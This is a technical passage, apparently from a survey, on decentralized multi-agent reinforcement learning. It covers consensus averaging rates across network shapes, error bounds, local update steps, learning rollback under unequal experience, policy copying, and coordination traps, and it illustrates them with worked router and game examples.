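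Chen and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that puts the same weight on every link. That weight must be below $1/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so setting it requires knowing $d_{\max}$. A designer who knows the whole graph can choose better weights than either rule gives. On a ring of ten agents, for instance, the agents agree faster with a weight of 0.456 per neighbour than with the Metropolis weight of 1/3. These rules use only the graph, but weights can also depend on how uncertain each agent's estimate is.

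### Rings, stars and complete networks

On a ring, every agent has two neighbours, and the Metropolis rule gives weights of 1/3 to each neighbour and to the agent itself. The eigenvalues are

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \cos\frac{2\pi m}{N}, \qquad m = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

With $N = 10$, the second largest eigenvalue is 0.873, and with $N = 30$ it is 0.985. The table gives the number of rounds needed to cut the slowest-decaying disagreement a hundredfold, using Metropolis weights throughout.

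| Network | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 34 | 314 |
| Star (one hub, all others linked only to it) | 44 | 136 |

Tripling the size of the ring multiplies the number of rounds needed by about nine, because $1-\lambda$ shrinks as $1/N^2$. The differences that averaging removes most slowly form a smooth wave around the ring, with high numbers on one side and low numbers on the other. Neighbours then hold almost equal numbers, so averaging barely changes them.

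Any two agents in a star are at most two links apart, but averaging is still slow because the hub has so many neighbours that the weight on each link is only $1/N$. In a star of 30, an outer agent therefore keeps 29/30 of its old number in every round. If the hub is reliable, it can instead collect all the numbers and send back their mean, but it then acts as a central computer.

A few extra links can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Cutting disagreement a hundredfold takes about 3,500 rounds in a ring of 100 agents, but only 58 if the same agents form a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges join up, so that each has four neighbours. According to *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020), the share of squared disagreement that one round removes is of order $1/N^2$ on a ring of $N$ agents and $1/N$ on such a grid, while one round removes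 all of it on a complete network.

Olshevsky (2014), in *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization*, showed that the ring's scaling is the worst case. With a "lazy" Metropolis matrix, in which every agent keeps at least half the weight on its own number, $1-\lambda$ is at least of order $1/N^2$ on any connected network. He also gave a modified update that needs a number of rounds proportional only to $N$. No method can improve on that scaling for every network, because a number may have to cross $N-1$ links.

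*Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) points out that a sparse network may be preferable even where every agent could reach every other, because each round takes less time and bandwidth. But a sparse network can need more messages in total. For ten agents, one round on the complete network takes 45 pairwise exchanges, while cutting disagreement a hundredfold on a ring takes 34 rounds, or 340 exchanges. Random pairing falls in between, at 79 exchanges for a hundredfold cut in root-mean-square disagreement, because each exchange between two agents drawn at random from all ten removes a ninth of the expected squared disagreement.

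A number of rounds that works in one network can therefore be far too small in another. DNA-MARL used five rounds for its actor-critic version with three or four agents. Five rounds leave half of the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement on a ring of ten agents, and 93% of it on a ring of 30.

### Error from sampling and from disagreement

New rewards keep pulling learning agents' estimates apart, so each exchange starts from different numbers. The agents also do not need perfect agreement if their estimates are still noisy for lack of data. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed Q-Learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) compares the error from disagreement with the error from noise for QD-learning with a fixed step size.

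In their version, each agent averages its whole table, not only the current entry, with its neighbours' tables at every time step and adds the Q-learning correction for the current state and joint action. It computes this correction from its old table, so it can do this while the messages are in transit. The analysis assumes bounded rewards, a connected network, and a symmetric, doubly stochastic weight matrix in which every agent gives its own table a positive weight. It also assumes that every state and joint action keeps coming up, and that the step size $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest weight any agent gives its own table.

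Lim and Lee split the error into the agents' distance from their mean table and the distance of that mean from the correct values. The effect of the starting values dies out geometrically, which leaves an error of order

$$C_1 \sqrt{\alpha} \;+\; C_2\, \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda}.$$

The first term comes from random sampling and would exist even with a single agent. The second comes from disagreement among agents and generalizes the gap between A's estimate and the mean in the earlier router table. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the disagreement term falls faster than the sampling term.

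The number of samples needed for an expected error of $\varepsilon$ follows from this. Let $M$ be the number of combinations of state and joint action, and suppose they all come up equally often. Up to constants and logarithms, the agents need

$$\max\left\{ \frac{t_{\text{mix}}\, M^2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^6},\; \frac{M^{5/2}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^4 (1-\lambda)} \right\}$$

samples, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the environment takes to forget its starting state. Only the second expression depends on the network. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles it but quadruples the first, so the network stops mattering once the agents want enough accuracy.

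For a rough idea of where that happens, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $M = 100$, the mixing time is five steps and rewards are at most 1, so no value exceeds 10. Ignoring constants, the network's expression is the larger one on a ring of 30 agents until the error falls to about 0.7. On a ring of ten, it is larger only until the error falls to about 6.4, which is hardly better than a guess.

These upper bounds are loose. The first expression has $(1-\gamma)^6$ where the best known result for a single agent has $(1-\gamma)^4$, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The bound also does not improve with more agents, and $M$ grows exponentially with the number of agents that act. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ than for predicting training time.

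A shrinking step size removes both error terms in the long run but slows learning. Cassano, Yuan and Sayed (2018), in *Multi-Agent Fully Decentralized Value Function Learning with Linear Convergence Rates*, explain that plain consensus methods with a constant step size settle only near the best solution, and they review several later methods that instead add a correction to remove the remaining bias. Their own corrected method evaluates a fixed policy from recorded data and, like that of Wai and colleagues, approaches the exact solution at a geometric rate. Its memory use does not grow with the number of recorded transitions.

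### Error from delay

Lim and Lee's agents communicate once per sample. Maity and colleagues avoid this with VRDQ, which divides training into epochs of $H$ samples and changes the $Q$-table only once per epoch.

1. During an epoch, each agent collects $H$ sampled next states for every state and action, and uses them to estimate how the environment behaves.
2. Meanwhile, it takes part in $L$ consensus rounds on the targets it calculated from the previous epoch's samples and its current table.
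3. At the end of the epoch, it moves its table a step towards the averaged targets.

The agents never wait for messages, but every update uses data that are one epoch old, so the first epoch produces no update. This lag does little harm because the environment is fixed, but it would be a problem if the environment were changing.

With $T$ samples per agent, the error falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{NT}$ whatever the shape of the network, with an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{2.5}$. The number of communication rounds grows only as $\log^2(NT)$. In simulations with 10 states, 5 actions and 100,000 time steps, the error fell as the number of agents rose, and with long enough epochs the shape of a 100-agent network did not affect the rate of convergence.

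The network affects the minimum length of training because the $L$ rounds have to fit into an epoch, and $L$ is proportional to $1/\ln(1/\lambda)$. If the unspecified constants in the theorem are taken as 1, with $T = 100{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a ring of ten agents needs 60 rounds in each epoch of about 720 samples. A ring of 30 needs 662 rounds in an epoch of about 667 samples. The larger ring would therefore communicate at almost every time step, and would save communication only with much longer training.

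The guarantee also covers networks that change over time. Maity and colleagues assume that, for some number $B$, any $B$ consecutive rounds together shrink disagreement by at least a fixed factor. The network may be disconnected in any single round. This assumption is weaker than the one in *Recent theoretical advances in decentralized distributed convex optimization* (2020), which bounds the number of rounds using the largest $\lambda$ of any single round. A disconnected round has $\lambda = 1$, which makes that bound infinite. With changing links, VRDQ keeps the same error rate but needs up to $B$ times as many rounds, and $B$ may grow with the number of agents.

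These results apply only to agents that pool independent samples of one common decision problem, drawn for every state and action as if from a simulator. Lim and Lee prove a slower convergence rate with no $N$-fold gain, but their analysis covers private rewards and data that arrive in the order the agents experience them.

### Several learning steps between exchanges

Agents with private rewards can also communicate less often by taking several local TD steps between exchanges. Hairi, Zhang and Liu (2024) analysed this in *Sample and Communication Efficient Fully Decentralized MARL Policy Evaluation* for a fixed policy, linear critics and a global state that every agent sees. Each agent takes $K$ local steps of size $\alpha$ towards its own return, so its critic drifts away from the team value. The paper bounds the resulting disagreement by a term proportional to $\alpha K$.

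For a desired squared error $\varepsilon$, $K$ can be as large as about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ without increasing the order of the number of samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agents need 10,000 samples and exchange critics 100 times instead of 10,000. Averaging $K$ TD errors into a single update before each exchange needs equally few exchanges but about a million samples, because the critic is updated only once per batch.

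The router example shows the effect of drift. Suppose again that $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that A, B and C each have a critic with a single weight, and that they run one consensus round after every $K$ local steps. The table shows A's long-run estimates for its two routes, each learned while A used only that route. The correct team values are 3.33 for the short route and 9.33 for the longer one.

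| Local steps | Short route, after exchange | Longer route, after exchange | Short route, before next exchange | Longer route, before next exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 9.31 | 3.50 | 9.30 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 9.17 | 4.70 | 9.06 |
| 100 | 6.13 | 8.77 | 8.58 | 8.28 |

With ten local steps between exchanges, A's estimates are biased towards its own return, but it still values the longer route much more highly than the short one. With 100, A prefers the longer route just after an exchange, but just before the next one it prefers the short route, as an independent learner would. An actor that learns throughout the cycle would spend part of it learning the selfish choice.

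However, the mean of the three estimates is correct in every row, because the earlier derivation for linear critics holds for any $K$. More rounds per exchange can therefore make up for rarer exchanges. If the routers run ten rounds after every 100 steps, A's estimate for the short route is 3.39 after the exchange, which is closer to the team value than with one round per step and takes a tenth of the messages. The estimate still drifts up to 7.58 before the next exchange, but the longer route stays ahead at 8.48. It is best to update the actor right after an exchange, before the estimate drifts. For neural critics that have drifted apart, averaging isn't guaranteed to keep the mean correct.

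Hairi and colleagues tested the method on 20 agents in a ring. Agents that exchanged critics every $K = 50$ steps converged within 200 exchanges, while agents that exchanged after every step had not converged after 400. The first group had used far more samples by then. The final error stayed low up to $K = 100$, but it rose and fluctuated more at 200 and 250. With their step size of $\alpha = 0.005$, $\alpha K$ was 0.5 at $K = 100$ and 1 at $K = 200$.

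The theorem is not a useful guide to this limit. It requires $\alpha K$ to be at most about $\eta^{N-1}/4$, where $\eta$ is the smallest nonzero weight in the mixing matrix. For the ring in the experiment, $\eta$ is 0.3, so the bound is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. The experiments worked with values of $\alpha K$ billions of times larger, so a designer has to find the practical limit by trial and error.

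Local steps can also reduce the number of messages, but they may require more samples. In a navigation task with nine agents and 20 local steps, the method needed about 250 exchanges, compared with more than 500 when the agents communicated after every step. But 250 exchanges correspond to 5,000 samples, about ten times as many as the agents that communicated after every step would have used if they needed not much more than 500 exchanges. Local steps are therefore a good choice when samples are easy to collect and radio time is scarce, but not when the reverse holds.

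### Hard and soft averaging

In all these methods, an exchange overwrites the agent's estimate with the average. Bolliger and colleagues, in a small course study at ETH Zurich, compared this "hard" averaging with a "soft" version, which adds a penalty for disagreement to the critic's loss:

$$\text{loss}_i = \text{prediction error}_i + \zeta \sum_j C_{ij}\, \frac{\|w^i - w^j\|^2}{\|w^j\|^2}.$$

Here $w^i$ are the weights of agent $i$'s critic, $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the link, and $\zeta$ sets the importance of agreement. With plain gradient steps, the penalty pulls each critic a little towards its neighbours, much as the $\kappa$ term does in QD-learning. Hard averaging changes the weights regardless of the effect on a critic's predictions. With soft averaging, the pull towards the neighbours stops where closer agreement would raise the prediction error by more than it lowers the penalty.

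The main experiments, on Spread with a common reward, used very light averaging. Each agent gave its own critic a weight of 99.9% and divided the remaining 0.1% among the other agents' critics. With ten agents, reducing disagreement a hundredfold would take over 4,000 exchanges at this rate.

Hard averaging was unstable with ten agents, but so was the centralised baseline, so this result alone doesn't prove that averaging was at fault. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that it was. When Bolliger and colleagues raised the share taken from the other agents to 5%, hard averaging became unstable with only three agents and failed to converge with more. Soft averaging stayed stable, although both learned more slowly. Replacing the complete network with a ring barely changed the scores and considerably reduced the amount of computation.

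Neither kind of averaging beat the version without it, as one would expect when agents share a common reward. There are no private rewards to combine, and agents that see the same transitions have few independent samples to pool. Averaging can only smooth out differences in starting weights and in the random batches of stored experience that each agent learns from. This gain is small, and merging neural critics that have learned from different viewpoints can damage all of them. The study therefore gives little evidence about settings with private rewards, where averaging can help more.

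### Signs of too little and too much averaging

Each agent can easily measure disagreement by comparing its critic's outputs with its neighbours' on the same inputs, just before and just after an exchange. For neural critics, outputs are a better measure than weights, because different weights can produce the same function.

When agents average too little, the gap between their critics follows a sawtooth, shrinking at each exchange and growing large before the next. With private rewards, agents with high rewards also overestimate the team's return and agents with low rewards underestimate it, as A did on the short route. A second test is to halve the step size. By Lim and Lee's formula, this should cut error from disagreement by about half, but error from sampling by only about 30%. If sampling dominates, extra rounds won't help, and the agents need more data or smaller steps.

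Too much averaging leaves the critics in close agreement but makes them less accurate. The most direct sign is a jump in prediction error right after an exchange, measured on the same batch of data. If the jumps grow with the weight on neighbours, as the instability did in the ETH study, the remedy is a smaller weight or a soft penalty. Less frequent exchanges can make the jumps larger, because the critics have more time to drift apart.

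With private rewards, the agents must measure this error against averaged targets. When A takes the short route and holds the correct team value of 3.33, its TD error on its own reward is about 0.67 at every step (1 + 0.9 × 3.33 − 3.33). An engineer who looked only at this error would wrongly conclude that averaging had damaged A's critic.

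## Averaging among agents that have learned different amounts or need different behaviour

Averaging can make some agents worse, even with well-chosen weights and frequent exchanges. This can happen when the agents' estimates differ in quality because some have trained longer or visited different states. It can also happen when different behaviour would serve the team better, because averaging makes the agents alike.

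### How equal weights undo learning

Suppose two agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. One has trained for a long time and estimates 9.5. The other has just joined and estimates 2. If they average with equal weights, both hold 5.75, and the experienced agent's error grows from 0.5 to 4.25.

If a beginner's estimate is 2 and an experienced agent's is 9.5, averaging sets both to 5.75. With a step size of 0.1 and a target fixed at 10, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The beginner could have reached about 5.75 alone in six updates, while the experienced agent now needs 21 to get back to 9.5. This damage is easy to miss because the pair's mean squared error falls from about 32 to 18.

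Unequal amounts of data cause a similar loss even when neither estimate is biased. Suppose that one agent has averaged 100 samples of variance 1, so its estimate has a variance of 0.01, and the other has a single sample, with a variance of 1. If the agents put weights $w$ and $1-w$ on their estimates, the variance of the result is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Equal weights give a variance of (0.01 + 1)/4, or about 0.25, which is about 25 times the first agent's own variance of 0.01. The variance is lowest when each weight is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, which here means proportional to the number of samples. Weights of 100/101 and 1/101 give a variance of 1/101, or about 0.0099. For two agents, equal weights increase the better-informed agent's variance whenever it has more than three times as many samples as the other.

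*Value Aggregation with Uncertainty in Online Decentralized MARL*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this loss "learning rollback" and attributes it to averaging value estimates of unequal uncertainty when agents have made different numbers of updates. Existing methods use convex averaging, which always gives a result between the lowest and highest estimates. If all the estimates are too low, as 9.5 and 2 are, no convex average can be more accurate than the best agent's estimate. The paper proposes adaptive global consensus, which adjusts the weights during training according to each agent's uncertainty. It reports faster convergence and bounded variance for agents that evaluate policies, with supporting experiments, and suggests neural networks as an extension.

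### Weights that follow experience

The simplest such rule uses sample counts. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as a way to combine value functions in federated learning, where agents train on their own data and a central server averages the results. On a network without a server, sample-count weights seem to conflict with the requirement that the columns of the mixing matrix sum to one. Agents can satisfy both by running consensus on two numbers, $n_i x_i$ and $n_i$, where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s estimate and $n_i$ its sample count. Each agent then divides its first result by its second, and the ratio approaches

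$$\frac{\sum_i n_i x_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

If the experienced agent above has 100 samples and the beginner has one, weighting their estimates by sample count gives both agents 952/101, or about 9.43. Each message then contains twice as many numbers.

A single count per agent is too crude when agents have explored different parts of the environment, because an agent can be an expert on one state and a beginner on another. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, therefore weight every table entry separately. Their $K$ agents learn the same task with the same rewards but explore with different policies, and a server averages their $Q$-tables every $\tau$ steps. The weight of agent $k$ for state $s$ and action $a$ is

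$$\frac{(1-\eta)^{-N^k(s,a)}}{\sum_j (1-\eta)^{-N^j(s,a)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning step and $N^k(s,a)$ is the number of times agent $k$ has visited the pair since the last exchange. Each visit multiplies the error left over from that exchange by $1-\eta$, so the rule weights every agent by the inverse of its leftover error. With $\eta = 0.05$, an agent with 25 visits counts 3.6 times as much as an agent with none.

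Woo and colleagues proved how much equal weights can cost. Ignoring logarithms and a start-up cost, equal averaging reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with at most

$$\frac{C_{\text{het}}}{K\,\mu_{\text{avg}}\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per agent. Here $\mu_{\text{avg}}$ is how often the agents visit the least-visited pair, averaged over all of them. The factor $C_{\text{het}}$ measures how unevenly they divide their visits. It is 1 if all agents visit every pair equally often, and it can reach $K$ if only one agent ever visits some pair, which cancels the benefit of having $K$ agents. With visit-based weights the factor disappears. Under either rule, the agents only need to cover all the pairs between them, so different experience is useful as long as the weights allow for it.

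The experiment by Woo and colleagues is an extreme case. It has two states and 20 actions, and each of 20 agents always takes its own action, so only one agent has data on any given state-action pair. The agents exchange tables every 50 steps. Equal averaging converged, but much more slowly than visit-based averaging. A rough calculation shows why. An agent visits each of its two pairs about 25 times between exchanges, while the other 19 agents return the old values for those pairs. With a fixed target and the learning steps that Woo and colleagues found best for each rule, one exchange moves the common estimate about 5% of the way to the target under equal weights and about 12% under visit-based weights. After ten exchanges, 60% of the original error remains under equal weights and 29% under visit-based weights.

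The two rules performed almost equally well when the agents exchanged tables after every step, because their tables hardly differ after one update. Equal averaging got worse as the interval grew. Visit-based averaging improved up to an interval of 50 steps and declined at 75 and 100, where the averaged estimates became too noisy. The proof does not cover these settings, because its limit on the interval works out to an eighth of a step.

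Visit-based weights also have drawbacks. The agents must send their counts along with their tables, which doubles the data they send. *Path Planning through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) adds that someone has to track every agent's visits to every state-action pair and recompute the weights at each exchange. The weights are also harder to set on a sparse network. After an exchange through a server, all agents hold the same table, so the visits since then explain all the differences between them. Neighbours on a ring still hold different tables after an exchange, so recent visits don't show whose estimate is better. Neural critics have no entries to count, so they need another measure of uncertainty.

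### Private rewards need a different remedy

All these weights rely on the agents estimating the same quantity. When routers A, B and C have private rewards and A takes the short route, their individual values are 10, 0 and 0, and the team value is 3.33. If A has 100 samples and the others have one each, weighting by sample count gives an estimate of 9.8. This is close to A's own return, so A would again prefer the short route, and uncertainty weighting would bring back the selfish objective that averaging was supposed to remove.

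Agents with private rewards can avoid rollback in other ways. They can exchange rewards, because a beginner's reward is as accurate as an expert's. Exchanging TD targets is more likely to cause rollback, because each target includes a prediction from the sender's critic. If agents exchange critics, new agents can first train alone or copy a neighbour's critic, then join the averaging once their estimates are reasonable. Averaging with equal weights is then harmless and leaves the team objective unchanged.

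### Copying the better neighbour

When one estimate is much better than the others, an agent might as well copy it. In the example where one agent has 100 samples and the other has one, copying gives a variance of 0.01, almost as good as the best average. Averaging is better when the estimates are of similar quality. If both agents had 100 samples, averaging would halve the variance to 0.005, while copying would not reduce it.

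An agent that copies also needs to know which neighbour is better. Recent return can work as a score. In *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (2026), which studies the control of small local electricity networks, equal averaging performed substantially worse than performance-weighted averaging throughout training, although a penalty-based rule did better than both. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) objects that a high return may only mean an easy environment. A robot in an empty corridor scores higher than one in a crowded hall, even if the second navigates better. One alternative is to weight agents by their recent improvement, and *Beyond Easy Clients* also accounts for the difficulty of each environment. Agents must also report their scores honestly, because one inflated score can spread a bad policy.

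### Averaging, copying and sharing experience in one task

Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared averaging with copying directly. At the University of Bologna, they trained agents with deep Q-learning, which represents the $Q$-function as a neural network and trains it on stored experience. Four agents had to collect items scattered over a plane within 300 steps. Each agent saw the three nearest agents and the three nearest items, and communicated with its two nearest neighbours in one of three ways:

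- **Averaging:** it combined its network weights with its neighbours'.
- **Copying:** it replaced its network with that of the neighbour with the highest recent average reward.
- **Experience sharing:** it added some of its neighbours' stored experiences to its own and trained on both.

The printed rule for averaging, with $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s network weights and $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours, is

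$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \frac1k\, \theta_j.$$

The agent's own weight is 1 and the neighbours' weights add up to $\alpha$, so the total is $1+\alpha$ rather than the 1 needed for an average. If all the agents already had identical networks, each exchange would multiply every network parameter by $1+\alpha$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ ten exchanges would make the parameters 2.6 times as large. Training between exchanges would have to keep reversing this growth. The intended weight on the agent's own $\theta_i$ is probably $1-\alpha$, which makes the total 1. The good results for averaging suggest that the program used a correction like this, and the published code could settle the question.

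The copying rule has a flaw too, because an agent's set of neighbours excludes the agent itself. As printed, the rule makes the best agent replace its network with a worse one at every exchange. Two agents that had only each other as neighbours would swap networks. With four agents and two neighbours each, the best network can be lost. This happens if three agents are close together and the fourth, far away, has the best network, because none of the three copies it and the fourth overwrites it. An agent should include its own score in the comparison and keep its network if no neighbour does better.

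Malucelli and colleagues compared the three strategies with independent deep Q-learning, centralised deep Q-learning and MAPPO, a centralised actor-critic method, training every method for 50 episodes. Averaging and experience sharing performed nearly as well as centralised deep Q-learning and were more stable than independent learning. Copying performed about as well as independent learning, and MAPPO did worse than both copying and independent learning. When the researchers ran the trained policies with 8, 16 and 32 agents, independent learners and copying agents took longer to collect everything, while the other three methods continued to perform well.

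The authors suggest that their copying rule was too simple. The reward is another likely reason. Every agent received 100 points for each visible item that anyone collected, and the other terms were mostly small corrections for collisions, time and movement. The agents therefore had similar scores, and the ranking used to choose which agent to copy depended largely on those corrections and on luck.

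This is weak evidence for averaging in general. All the agents started together, trained at the same rate and needed the same skill, so there was no reason for rollback. MAPPO may have performed poorly because it cannot reuse old experience and fifty episodes is a short training run. The study reports 42 training runs, although six methods with ten random seeds each would make 60.

The three strategies also differ in the resources they use. A copying agent needs only one network, however many neighbours it has, while the other two strategies need more resources as the number of neighbours grows. All three stayed below 25 megabytes for up to ten neighbours. Experience sharing scaled most efficiently, but it reveals an agent's observations, actions and rewards, which the other two keep private.

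### Copying among 500 agents

Copying did much better in a study with more agents and more informative scores. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, trained 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid. Mean-field control is for large populations of interchangeable agents with a common objective. It simplifies the problem by letting each agent respond to the population's distribution over the grid instead of to every other agent individually.

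In each of 150 iterations, every agent does the following.

1. It takes 20 steps and records what happened. In place of its own reward, it records the mean of the rewards it can collect from agents within range.
2. It trains its own $Q$-network on these records and derives a policy from it.
3. It follows this policy for another 20 steps and adds up its own discounted rewards to obtain a score $\sigma^i$.
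4. It broadcasts its policy and score, then adopts one of the policies in range, possibly its own. The probability of choosing agent $j$'s policy is proportional to $\exp(\sigma^j/\tau)$.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the agents favour high scores. The $Q$-networks learn from the population's reward, but each agent's score uses only its own reward, because the population's average reward would be the same for all agents and could not be used to rank their policies.

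Whether copying helps depends on the game. Benjamin and Abate write agent $i$'s return as $h(b(\pi^i), f(n_i))$, where $b$ is the quality of its policy regardless of what the others do, and $n_i$ is the number of agents with the same policy. The return rises with both $b$ and $f$. $f$ increases with $n_i$ in a coordination game, such as agreeing on a place to meet, and decreases with $n_i$ in an anti-coordination game, such as spreading out to cover an area.

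For example, suppose that two agents have different policies, and the better policy has quality 1. Sharing a policy multiplies the return by 1.2 in the coordination game and by 0.8 in the anti-coordination game. The table shows what happens if the weaker agent copies the stronger one.

| Game | Quality of the weaker policy | Mean return before | Mean return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
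| Anti-coordination | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the coordination game, copying improves both quality and agreement. In the anti-coordination game, it helps only if the weaker policy's quality is below 0.6, because the gain in quality then outweighs the loss of diversity.

Benjamin and Abate proved that one round of copying raises the expected average return in coordination games if the scores rank the policies correctly. For anti-coordination games, they had to assume that any gain in quality, however small, outweighs any loss of diversity. Taken literally, this assumption excludes every game in which diversity matters and the return varies continuously, because a tiny gain in quality cannot make up for a large loss of diversity. The assumption is more plausible for games with a limited set of policies that differ clearly in quality.

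Neither definition covers games in which one agent profits at another's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector playing against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If the cooperator copies the higher scorer, both agents defect and the average return falls from 2.5 to 1. The formula cannot represent this game, because defection would need the higher base quality to earn more when the agents differ, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

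Benjamin and Abate tested two coordination games and four anti-coordination games, with five runs of each. Agents' broadcast ranges ran from 20% to 100% of the grid's diagonal. With only one round of communication, copying agents clearly beat independent learners in all six games at every range. They also beat the "centralised" learner, except in the coordination games, where the shorter ranges did worse. Longer ranges gave higher returns in the coordination games, but shorter ranges generally did better in the anti-coordination games, most clearly when the agents had to spread out over several targets.

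The advantage over centralised learning means less than it seems to, because the centralised learner was one arbitrary agent that trained on its own 20 steps and sent its policy to the other 499. Centralised training usually means using the experience of all the agents. Independent learners barely improved, partly because the settings were deliberately chosen to allow very little data and training per iteration. Most of the gain came from selecting policies rather than exchanging rewards, since copying agents did only slightly worse, mainly at the longest ranges, when they recorded only their own rewards.

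### How the damage shows and how to test for it

Learning rollback appears in the learning curves of individual agents. After each exchange, the beginners' returns jump, while the experienced agents' returns drop and then recover before the next exchange. The team's average can rise throughout, so an engineer should plot the best and worst agents separately. The beginners' curves also help distinguish rollback from the merging of incompatible neural networks, because beginners gain from the exchange in a rollback but can get worse when the networks do not match.

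The most important control is a run of independent learners with the same data and starting weights. If the experienced agents do better alone than in the network, averaging is hurting them. When all agents share the same task and rewards, a second run with visit-based averaging weights shows whether unequal experience is the cause. The experiment by Woo and colleagues suggests that the gap between equal and visit-based weights should widen as the exchange interval grows, so it is useful to compare the two at several intervals.

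When agents lose diversity, the return levels off too low instead of following a sawtooth, and their policies become nearly identical. The clearest sign is that the team improves when communication gets worse. Benjamin and Abate found this in a game where agents had to spread out around a ring. Several broadcast ranges gave higher returns when every link failed 90% of the time than when there were no such failures. Raising the number of communication rounds from one to ten lowered the returns of the shorter ranges in the target-coverage game, but in the coordination games it brought them almost level with those of the longer ranges.

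Comparing only with independent learners would not have revealed this damage, because agents that copied policies beat them in every game. A designer therefore also has to vary the range or the number of rounds. Another useful control is a run in which agents copy a randomly chosen neighbour, which makes policies more alike without selecting good ones. The centralised learner did something similar by giving every agent the policy of an arbitrary one. It hardly learned in the anti-coordination games and did worse than independent learners in the ring game.

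Copying can also fail because the scores are unreliable. When Benjamin and Abate set the temperature close to zero, so that agents always adopted the policy with the highest score in range, returns were generally lower and varied more between runs. A score from 20 steps is noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores often belongs to a lucky policy. If scoring each policy over more steps steadies the learning curves, noisy scores were the problem, but if the return stays low, the agents have probably become too similar.

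## Why agents that agree on the team's value may still fail to cooperate

Even if averaging works perfectly and every agent has an accurate critic for the team's return, the agents can still settle on a worse outcome than they could reach together. Each agent improves its own policy while taking the others' behaviour as given, but the better outcome may require several agents to change at once.

### A trap for two agents

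The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on agents that influence mainly their neighbours contains a small example. Two agents repeatedly choose between actions $a$ and $b$. Both receive 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ. For two routers, $a$ could be a faster radio channel and $b$ the current one. The agents have no conflicting interests, private rewards or hidden information. If agent 1 chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, the expected reward is

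$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

The slope of $J$ in $p$ is $3q - 1$, so agent 1 gains from choosing $a$ more often only if agent 2 chooses it more than a third of the time. The same holds with the agents swapped. Suppose that both choose $a$ a quarter of the time. For agent 1, $a$ is then worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and $b$ is worth 0.75, so it chooses $a$ less often. Agent 2 does the same, which further lowers the value of $a$ for agent 1. They end up always choosing $b$ and earning 1, although they could earn 2 by both choosing $a$. Neither agent gains by switching to $a$ alone, because it would then earn nothing.

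Averaging cannot help, because both agents already receive the team's reward and the values of 0.5 and 0.75 are correct. A critic for joint actions would correctly value $(a,a)$ at 2, but agent 1's actor would still weight that value by how often agent 2 chooses $a$.

A single controller that picked both actions would not get stuck at $(b,b)$. It would assign a probability $x_{ij}$ to each pair of actions $(i,j)$. Its expected reward would be $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, so moving probability from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$ would always increase it. Separate actors can also represent the best policy, $p = q = 1$, but to get there from $(b,b)$ they must pass through a stage where their choices often differ.

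If both agents follow the gradient of $J$ at the same rate, the outcome depends on the sum $p + q$. The sum rises if it starts above 2/3 and falls if it starts below, so 2/9 of all starting points lead to the trap. Agents that start by choosing actions at random avoid it. Averaging their policies would not change the outcome, because replacing $p$ and $q$ with their mean leaves the sum unchanged.

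### The same trap with private rewards

Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. Each of the two agents moves between places A, B and C. At A, an agent can stay and earn 1 per step, or leave for B, where it earns nothing. If both agents are at B, each moves to C with probability 0.9 and earns 10 there. An agent that is alone at B waits or goes back to A.

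The two agents together earn 6.18 per step on average if both always choose to leave A, and 1.87 if both always choose to stay. But when both almost always stay, an agent that leaves more often mostly waits alone at B. Each percentage point it adds to its probability of leaving lowers the team's reward by about 0.047 per step. Meetings at B are too rare to make up for this while both agents seldom leave. Zhang and colleagues proved that agents who start close enough to always staying will converge to that policy.

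Networked averaging serves a purpose here because each agent sees only its own reward. But the proof assumes that the agents follow the exact gradient of the team's reward, which is better information than any averaging scheme could provide.

### Hidden information

In another example by Zhang and colleagues, one agent pushes a second agent along a row of three positions. The first agent has two actions, which push the second agent one position left or right. A push against the end of the row leaves the second agent in place, and the second agent has no choices to make. The team earns 1 whenever the second agent is at either end. The first agent cannot see the second agent's position, so it can only choose a fixed probability of pushing left.

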